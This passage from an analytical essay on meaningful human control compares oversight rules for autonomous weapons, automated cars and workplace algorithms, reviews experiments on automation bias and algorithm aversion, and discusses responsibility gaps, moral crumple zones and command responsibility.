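Firlej and Taeihagh found the same split within one government. They studied public American documents from 2012 to 2018, first each department's general policy and then the detailed rules that implemented it. The main document for weapons was the Pentagon's 2012 directive. For cars, it was AV 3.0, voluntary guidance in which the Department of Transportation planned to let "driver" and "operator" refer to an automated system as well as a person.

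Firlej and Taeihagh reviewed federal guidance and state laws for cars and found no equivalent of the directive's demand for human judgment. Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. required a licensed driver who was ready to take over, but none specified which tasks the driver had to perform or in what circumstances. Florida, Michigan, Arizona and several other states required no driver in the car. Firlej and Taeihagh concluded that states cared mainly about safety and treated a human driver as a backup until the technology improved.

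From these rules they built a typology of direct and indirect control. Direct control covers three arrangements:

- A person operates the system continuously, as an ordinary driver does.
- A person can override a system that otherwise acts by itself.
- A remote person does either of these over a data link.

Indirect control includes the testing and legal review that give people grounds to trust a system. It also includes ethical guidance that designers build in beforehand, such as what a car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. Regulators had done very little about such guidance.

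The typology shows where in a system's life a person acts, which is more informative than asking how "autonomous" the system is. But it is less helpful for judging whether the person's role is meaningful. Firlej and Taeihagh describe two weapons that select their own targets. The first has no override, while the second has one that the operator has very little time to use. They ask whether a human controls the second weapon, but their typology can't answer this because it requires only an operator, suitable credentials and an override for this kind of control, with no minimum time to use the override.

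The typology has another gap when applied to labour law. A reviewer who reinstates a courier after two weeks neither designed the system nor intervened while it was operating, so her work fits no obvious category. This matters little for weapons and cars, where a correction after the event usually comes too late, but it is a problem for extending the typology to decisions that people can reverse.

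Even the phrase "human in the loop" has different meanings. Firlej and Taeihagh use it for a person who is constantly engaged with the system, while Baum and Laux use it for anyone the system needs in order to produce a decision. A manager who clicks "approve" once a day is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition but not by Firlej and Taeihagh's.

Some of the policies have changed since 2018. Firlej and Taeihagh pointed out that the old weapons directive let officials waive both the testing requirements and the operator's ability to intervene in cases of urgent military need, leaving only the legal review of the weapon. The 2023 rewrite kept a waiver for urgent need but added the AI principles on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. Firlej and Taeihagh also likened California's combination of design rules and remote operators to the weapons policy. The state has since given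 emergency officials some authority over driverless fleets. The federal government, which had relied on voluntary guidance, has voted for global driving rules but has not yet adopted them domestically.

The military rules may change further. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The main contrast between weapons and cars remains.

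### Moving each rule to another field

Applying a rule in another field shows how much of it depends on the field it was written for. Suppose an army had to review a missile strike within two weeks if survivors asked it to. The rule's main purpose is to reverse the harm, for example by reinstating a courier. It would fail in that purpose here because the deaths could not be undone, but other parts of it would still be useful. Prompt written reasons would let survivors show what the attackers had got wrong, for example that a vehicle on the target list was a school bus. The review could also protect other people if the army had to stop using that target list until the review was complete.

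Labour law's test of whether an approval is real could also be useful before a strike. An officer who approves a target within seconds would probably fail California's version, even if no missile could be launched without her approval, because she has no time to analyse the system's output together with other information. Neither the American directive nor the UN text includes such a specific test, but armed forces could adopt one without waiting for a treaty. The test would suit weapons whose targets a person approves one by one, but for a munition that finds its own target it would have to ask for information about the area and the weapon, because the officer is approving a mission.

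Suppose a platform's software showed a reviewer the message "This courier will be suspended in ten seconds unless you object." Ten seconds can be enough for a driver because she can see most of what she needs to know through the windscreen, but the reviewer needs delivery records, the courier's explanation and perhaps a map of the building. Her role would also change from approving suspensions to stopping them, since a suspension would go ahead if she did nothing, and the Platform Work Directive does not allow that. The platform would save staff time, because 300 suspensions a day would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each, instead of 100 hours.

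But the ten seconds are only one part of the level 3 rule. The car must also make its request more insistent, check that the driver is attentive before handing over control, and stop if she doesn't respond. These parts adapt well to a dismissal. The software could refuse an approval from a reviewer who had not opened the courier's file. If nobody decided in time, the courier could keep her account, which is the equivalent of stopping the car. A platform would then need someone on call for urgent cases, such as complaints of violence.

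Driving rules also show the limits of such checks. A reviewer can open a file without reading it, much as a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. If a driver is repeatedly inattentive, a Level 2 car turns off its driver-assistance system for the rest of the journey. A platform could likewise stop showing the software's recommendations to a reviewer who approved everything, so that she had to assess cases from the evidence alone.

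Limits on area and duration transfer more easily. Managers of a warehouse chain could restrict shift-scheduling software to one warehouse for four weeks, after which it would stop unless they renewed its authority. They could also adapt two other ideas from the UN talks. A cap on engagements would become a cap on changes, so the software would need a manager's approval to continue after moving, say, 50 shifts. The rule against a weapon changing its own mission would stop the software from starting to use new data, such as sick leave, without permission.

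These limits would contain a mistake and force somebody to look at the results, but they would not make the schedule fair. A system like Deliveroo's in Bologna could penalise sick riders even if it ran in only one city for one month. In war, a commander can choose a small patch of empty sea and be fairly sure that no civilians are there, but a scheduling system affects workers wherever it operates. Managers would therefore also need limits on how the system may treat people, such as a minimum notice period or a ban on counting sick days.

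In all three transfers, the original number or boundary becomes much less useful, but the arrangement around it often still works. A safe default, an approval that expires and a reviewer with real authority make sense in every field. The right amount of time differs between fields because it depends on what the person has to find out.

### Two general frameworks

Researchers have tried to state such common elements directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, wanted to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into something that developers could use. They worked with an automated car and a hiring system, partly because the two differ so much in time pressure. They proposed four properties:

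1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays within it. Designers specify where the system ought to work as well as where it can.
2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, the situation and one another's abilities.
3. People have the ability and authority to control the system, in proportion to their responsibility for it.
4. Each action of the AI has an explicit link to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility.

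The first property extends the operational design domain of driving rules to cover what a system ought to do, as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure a person, but its proper use is to drive nails. A munition may be able to detect an airport's radar, but its planners can still decide that it ought not to attack that radar. People disagree, however, about what a system ought to do. In the hiring example, the employer may want to reduce discrimination, while applicants may care about how they present themselves. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries will stay blurred and that checking them will not give a yes-or-no answer.

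The second property can fail when a driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software treats her as being in control, so that nobody is steering. In hiring, the software may score something other than what the employer means by "teamwork", and the employer will not notice if it sees only the score.

The fourth property is that people should know, when they make a decision, that they are responsible for what the machine will do as a result, and that others should later be able to readily identify the human decisions behind an outcome. Identifying those decisions requires records of choices about design and policy as well as use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

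The third property comes closest to a usable test. It draws on earlier work by Flemisch and others, who held that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority and that her authority should not exceed her ability. A car fails this test if it alerts its driver at the last second, because she is responsible for something she cannot do. An employer fails if its managers are responsible for hiring but see the assessments only after the selection has finished. ETSC objects to the newest level 2 rules on similar grounds, saying they leave a fully responsible driver too little time to step in.

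Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system completely missing any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. But having all four is not sufficient, and each comes in degrees. They write that deciding how much is enough generally requires "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis" of the particular case, so the framework cannot establish that a system is acceptable.

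Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, aimed for something still more general. He reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare, though not employment, and derived nine principles. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions themselves. The others are:

- distinguishing people close to the machine's operation from those further away, such as designers and regulators;
- considering the whole system and how its parts interact;
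- using meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them;
- improving the machine and its users over time, through experience, training and updates;
- involving a broad range of affected people and organisations;
- making clear what the human and the machine each do;
- building in backups in case something fails.

Calvert arranges the people involved by their distance from the machine. The user is at the centre, with a remote supervisor if there is one, followed by designers and trainers, then regulators and society at large. This helps to identify people whom a narrower account leaves out. For example, Calvert observes that Kwik's account of control over weapons concentrates on the operator and omits others who can influence the weapon. Applied to a level 4 car, Calvert's scheme would direct attention to the engineers and officials who do most of the controlling. For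 a diagnostic system in a hospital, he wants an explicit statement of whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier has ultimate responsibility, which a hospital could fail to provide.

Still, most of the framework only describes a system. Nearly every machine has users, designers and regulators, so an analyst could draw Calvert's diagram for a badly controlled one as easily as for a good one. A system can fail the tracing condition if no capable and knowledgeable person exists, but that was already true before Calvert included the condition in his framework. He says that the tracking condition is harder to capture, and leaves the details to each field. He and his colleagues have developed a score for tracing in automated driving, but someone would have to set a pass mark before it could serve as a test. He calls the framework "guidance" and regards the breadth of meaningful human control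 as a strength, but a concept this broad will seldom rule anything out. For instance, he answers Cummings by treating certification, the main rival to meaningful human control, as part of it, since the certifier is human too.

One definition could serve all three fields if it set only a minimum, that nobody should be responsible for controlling something they lack the knowledge, time or authority to control. Each field would then have to add its own thresholds. No single body could impose them on armies, carmakers and employers, and governments have struggled to agree on weapons alone. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that in November 2026 Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate", and states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A court or regulator could apply the minimum without such an agreement.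 It would rule out giving an operator half a second to judge whether a gun should fire, or a reviewer ten seconds to judge a dismissal. Twenty minutes might be enough for the reviewer, but that depends on how people behave when they have the time and power to disagree with a machine.

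## Do people overrule the machine when they have the power to?

People often overrule machines, but they are not good at choosing when. A good overseer rejects the machine's wrong outputs and accepts its right ones, but in experiments people accept some wrong advice and reject a good deal of advice that would have helped them. A veto therefore guarantees little, even if the overseer has all the time and knowledge that the rules demand.

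Automation bias leads overseers to accept wrong outputs. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

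### Why people accept wrong outputs

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by signing a dismissal that the worker's file contradicts. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the driver of a level 2 car lets it drift towards a barrier.

The simplest reason people don't overrule the machine is workload. Accepting a recommendation takes far less effort than checking it, and overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, as Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has pointed out (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

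Rare errors also make people careless. If a machine is wrong once in a thousand cases, an overseer who checks every case will usually find nothing wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore make its overseer worse at catching the errors that remain, and UNECE fears this will happen with level 2 cars.

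Some people defer to machines because they believe machines are more often right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed people in nine countries and found that about 46% agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Deferring makes sense where that belief is true, but someone who believes it of AI in general has little reason to look for cases where a particular system fails.

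The last cause is that overseers risk more blame for disagreeing with the machine. An overseer who rejects a correct recommendation has visibly caused the resulting harm, while one who approves a wrong recommendation can blame the machine. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Approving a recommendation can feel like inaction, so a cautious overseer may prefer it even when she has doubts.

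### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to military advice from AI. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

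In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

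How readily they switched to the AI's answer depended on how much they had heard and read about AI. The estimated probability of switching was 19% for the least familiar, 29% in the middle of the range and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, people with some knowledge of AI trust it too much because they haven't yet learned where it fails.

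However, switching to the AI's answer does not necessarily show automation bias. The AI's advice was right about half the time, and participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. The curve shows who was most willing to follow the AI, but not who made the most mistakes by doing so.

A follow-up study came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment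 for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Without adjustment, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that testing was extensive and in 4.6% when they read that it was unfinished, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). This is encouraging for the American weapons directive, which relies on test results to justify a commander's confidence, because the results can do that only if officers take them into account.

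Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The rejection figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a person who was right from the start and stayed right after the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice. The published percentages use a total of 1,592 rounds, which is close to the number in which civilians received any AI advice (702 people did five easier rounds each and received advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds). The result for wrong advice is more robust, because the cadets were better at the task and so had more correct answers to abandon.

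The experiment can't show why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI, but it also selects its students, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The task also put them under far less pressure than combat would, since it took about twelve minutes and nobody would die if they were wrong.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Its wider account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, according to the magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. One source said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, using the time to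 make sure that the target was male, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024).

The army denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that a strike would be lawful (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024).

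*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter unless the army gives them access to its systems. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. But the army's denial does not entirely contradict the source's account, since the army described what analysts must do and the source described what he did.

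If the source's account is accurate, his veto could have caught only one kind of mistake. Checking that a target is male will reveal that the system has marked a woman, but not that it has marked a male civilian. Giving him five minutes would have made little difference unless he also had to look at the evidence. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem lies more in the rules than in the officer's conduct, because he could follow them carefully and still approve targets on weak evidence. They distinguish this from automation bias. When an organisation orders its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the order are at fault.

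### Sharing the wheel or taking it back

A driver can overrule a level 2 car by turning the wheel, but she may not do so in time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compares two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. In shared control, both apply force to the wheel all the time, and the driver continuously corrects the car. In traded control, the car steers alone until the driver applies more than a slight force to the wheel. She then has full authority over the steering until she has relaxed her grip for more than a second.

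The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road, where the driver had to overtake slower vehicles with traffic coming the other way. Each driver did one trial with fully manual steering, then four with shared and four with traded control in random order. At some point in every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened.

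With shared control, drivers reacted much sooner to the failure (by 1.33 standard deviations), kept a longer minimum time to collision and needed less peak force. The difference in reaction time may be partly due to the method, because the researchers detected a driver's response differently in the two modes. The longer time to collision does not have this problem, and it suggests that drivers correct a car better if they never stop steering it.

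After each trial, the drivers rated how much control they felt they had, how responsible they felt and how well they and the car understood each other. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, but found only one. The more a driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her, although the car was following a pre-recorded path and had no understanding of any driver. Contrary to the prediction, drivers reported more control in trials where they had reacted more slowly. A driver's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that she would intervene in time.

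The researchers treat these results as preliminary. The drivers also had an advantage over ordinary motorists because they knew that the system might cause a collision, and it created a risk of one about every two minutes. Someone who has driven for a year without a failure will expect one much less. Earlier research summarised by the Delft team found that drivers become less vigilant and react more slowly when they change from driving to monitoring. Two of the Delft drivers similarly reported feeling less responsible on a monotonous straight road or in light traffic.

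Interviews with Tesla owners show how trust can grow on real roads. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed what 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software said. The researchers looked for remarks about safety, trust and particular manoeuvres, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. In 26 remarks, drivers said they felt safe with the car's braking, but in seven of these the car had not braked as they wished. Two drivers felt safe because they could take over quickly, and one of them almost always kept a foot on the accelerator so that he could override sudden braking.

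That is a reasonable use of a veto, but other drivers had partly given theirs up. One did not want to be "bothered with changing lanes" and was sure the car would do it properly. Another said the system let her stop watching the lane lines and look out for other dangers. She may well notice a falling ladder sooner, but she is also less likely to notice when the car follows the wrong lines through roadworks. These drivers volunteered through social media and had chosen to test the software, so they were probably keener on it than most. The interviews also recorded what they said rather than where they looked.

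### Choosing whom to hire

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

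A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The experimenters showed participants what the AI favoured and told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed both AIs equally, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

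Yet the AI changed whom participants chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to prefer women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. They rejected much of its advice without singling out the discriminatory part. This is the clearest evidence that people can override a system often and still oversee it poorly.

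Money may explain part of the result. The generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one (91% accuracy against 85% for hiring), so a participant who corrected its discrimination could expect to earn less. Real recruiters may face the same conflict. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

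The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that publicised the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The results support the first claim better than the second. Participants carried over some of the AI's bias, but the experiment had no group in which the AI decided without a human, so it does not show that human oversight increased discrimination.

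### What a reversal rate can show

Employers and regulators can count how often reviewers reverse a system's decisions, but the count is hard to interpret. In the Texas survey, for example, nearly half of the deactivated workers said they were later cleared. This could mean that the reviewers were conscientious, that the algorithm was very poor, or both. A rate close to zero could mean either that the system is excellent or that the reviewers approve everything.

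Two reviewers may each reverse 5% of decisions, one by finding the mistakes and the other by picking cases almost at random. To tell them apart, someone independent would have to recheck a sample of the decisions they upheld as well as those they reversed. The upheld decisions matter more because they include any mistakes the reviewers missed.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021) used evidence of this kind to assess 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms in government, and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Second, because of this, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism of its software by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame that human, who had little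 chance of preventing it.

He proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution, in two stages. First, before using an algorithm, an agency must justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can go ahead only if it wins approval.

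In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) also called for evidence, arguing that humans should supervise AI only in cases where their supervision has been proved to prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes a similar proposal. The final Act requires competence and awareness of automation bias, but neither proves that a particular overseer catches errors.

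Green's first claim is too sweeping. The Parliament Magazine, which is itself cautious about oversight, gives examples of child welfare experts who overrode mistaken advice and drivers who stepped in when an automated car got into danger. The cadets at West Point rejected most of the wrong advice they received. But these successes strengthen the case for his remedy, because if oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an institution has to find out whether its own arrangement works.

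The second stage is harder to apply outside civilian government. An army will not publish how its officers select targets, and a delivery platform does not answer to voters. But there are substitutes. The senior officials who review new American weapons could ask for evidence about the operators as well as the weapon, and platforms in the EU must already consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems. In the first stage, an agency may also find that its algorithm is more accurate than its staff and that its overseers make no difference. It would then have to stop using the algorithm or defend it without citing human oversight as a safeguard.

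### What might improve overriding

Training is the most common remedy, and the difference between cadets and civilians is a reason to think it can help. But in Horowitz and Kahn's results, people moderately familiar with AI were the most willing to follow it, so a short course that only makes staff comfortable with a system might increase automation bias. Explaining the system is not enough either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and working with it over several rounds. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs make users question the output and verify it.

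In one such design, the overseer decides before she sees the machine's answer. A fraud reviewer would read the courier's file and record her own view before the software revealed its score. She could then compare the two, and the record would show how often she abandons a correct view. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, but deciding first didn't always stop people from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, civilians still followed it nearly a fifth of the time. How much deciding first helped is unknown, because the experiments had no group that saw the advice first. This design also takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole task herself. A driver can't stop to write down her own view of each bend, but shared steering has a similar effect because she is always doing part of the task.

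Protection from reprisal addresses a cause of deference that training cannot. An overseer who can see that the machine is wrong may still approve its output to avoid trouble with her boss. But the Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that legal protection like that in the Platform Work Directive may not be enough, because the professionals described loyalty to their employer more than fear of punishment. An employer may have to tell its staff plainly that it wants them to disagree with the system when the evidence contradicts it.

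Organisations can also insert deliberate errors, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. This helps with the problem of rare errors, because staff who know that some mistakes are planted have a reason to keep looking. It also supplies the evidence that Green wants. The indirect support for the method is good, since people make fewer automation bias errors with systems whose accuracy varies. But it is harder to use with cars and weapons, where planted errors could hurt people. Carmakers would have to use simulators, and an army could plant false targets only in exercises.

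A delivery platform could run such a test every week. For example, it could add 20 false fraud cases and 20 sound ones to its reviewers' queue, and make sure none of them affects a real courier. If the reviewers reject 18 of the false cases and uphold 19 of the sound ones, the platform has good evidence that they exercise real control. If they reject only six of the false cases, it has to give them more time or better information, or stop treating their approval as a safeguard. Showing reviewers their results would also give them the feedback that the recruiters and bankers said they lacked.

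## Who answers for the outcome when human control fails?

When an automated system makes a mistake, nobody may have controlled it well enough to deserve the blame, or the blame may unfairly fall on the person nearest the machine, who controlled very little. Compensation is a separate matter, because an insurer or a company can pay for a harm that was nobody's fault.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias began from the view that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. Normally a manufacturer passes control of a machine, and with it responsibility, to the operator through a manual that explains what the machine will do. For example, an operator who uses a candle properly and burns down her house is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible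 if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn during use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. No operator's command caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, since the lift had changed its own settings after installation. The lift may not have been faulty, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", cases where nobody had enough control to be responsible.

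Matthias's argument works better for blame than for compensation. The law already makes some people pay for harms they could not foresee, and he himself mentioned insurance as a way to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. He also conceded that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without warning customers of the danger. The manufacturer would then answer for the earlier decision to put the machine into use rather than for its particular error.

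In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He argued that the programmers deserve blame only if they were negligent, and they may have told the army about the weapon's limits. The more autonomous the weapon is, the more blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander did not choose the target. The machine can't be blamed either, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to be held responsible for their choices.

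Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, partly because the victim's relatives deserve to know who killed him and why. He therefore concluded that it would be unethical to use weapons so autonomous that nobody could be held responsible for the deaths they caused. He didn't think the weapons of 2007 were that autonomous, and likened them to artillery, whose shells sometimes land off target. But he doubted that requiring human approval would solve the problem. If a pilot fires because software has wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far she is responsible.

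### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described the opposite problem, in which a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points out that Airbus knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. The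 controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under the American rules she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, officials can find no malfunction except in the human. The ten seconds in the level 3 driving rules could have the same effect if courts took them as proof that every driver had a fair chance to respond.

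Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had typed the commands, but the machine had indicated that no dose was delivered, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish notes that the public heard of these accidents only after months of inquiry. She expects moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, mostly right after highly publicised accidents, when reporters have little to go on. Her cases show that this happens, but not how often, because they are a handful of famous accidents.

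### Matching blame to control

Matthias and Elish both assume that fair blame requires control. This implies a test that each person's blame should match her ability and authority to control what happened, which is close to the rule of Flemisch and others that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. The test counts control that people exercised long before the accident, so an engineer who disabled a car's brakes in January may deserve more blame for a crash in March than the person in the driving seat. The tracing condition requires that at least one suitably informed person exists, while this test determines how much blame each person deserves.

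Under this test, an army also can't close Sparrow's responsibility gap just by announcing that the commander is always responsible. Unless it gives her the knowledge and means to control the weapon, it only makes her a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for what she couldn't control. Sparrow himself objected that this would be unfair to the commander.

### Commanders

A prosecutor can charge a commander over her own attack or over crimes that her subordinates committed. Charges over her own attack require a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to them. Knowing only that there is a risk is generally not enough. A commander who expects her munition to hit a radar, but realises that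 it might hit a hospital, is therefore hard to convict even if she was careless.

Command responsibility, which covers crimes by subordinates, is less demanding about what she knew. The prosecutor must show that:

- the forces were under her effective command and control;
- she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing crimes or about to do so;
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent the crimes or have them investigated;
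- the crimes resulted from her failure to control the forces properly.

Under the "should have known" standard, a court can convict a commander for careless ignorance. But command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a munition can't commit one. If the soldiers who launched it had no criminal intent either, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

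An unpredictable weapon makes the prosecutor's task even harder. To prove what the commander knew, the prosecutor needs evidence that somebody could have told her how the weapon would behave. If it did something that testers had never seen, she can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists foreseeability among the basic conditions of moral responsibility, along with autonomy, knowledge and capability. Perversely, officers therefore have a stronger defence when their army understands its weapon poorly.

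The best reply is that deploying a system one doesn't understand can itself be the fault. If the commander knew that she could not predict the weapon's effects, she could have refused to launch it or picked another. Sparrow considered a version of this reply in which the officer accepts the risk by sending the weapon into action, and found it unfair to her once the weapon really chooses its own targets. But the reply only has to blame her for the decision to launch, not for the weapon's choice of target. It also applies to the officials who approved the weapon after weak tests. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

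This reply is convincing as an account of blame, but criminal law only partly matches it. Launching a poorly understood weapon is reckless, but the Rome Statute mostly punishes acts committed with intent and knowledge, so military discipline may be more likely than a war crimes trial. The reply also doesn't cover the radar-hunting munition that kills a family after everyone involved has taken reasonable care. Sparrow accepted that such accidents happen in any war. He objected to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible, and armies could keep those cases rare by refusing to use weapons they cannot predict.

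Stop Killer Robots welcomed measures in the March 2026 version of the UN text that would help users understand how these weapons function. The campaign wants them for the sake of human control, but training would also help prosecutors, because an officer trained on a weapon's weaknesses can't easily claim not to have known about them.

### States

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody can identify a guilty soldier. The injured state has to show that the conduct was attributable to the other state and broke international law. A weapon's unpredictability is less of an obstacle to holding a state responsible than to convicting a soldier, but it still matters because the duty to take precautions depends on what was feasible at the time.

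Enforcement is difficult. Courts in one country usually cannot hear claims about another country's military operations, and the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took the United States to that court over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. The victims' families received compensation under a 1996 settlement, in which the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, but no court decided who was to blame.

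### The Tempe crash

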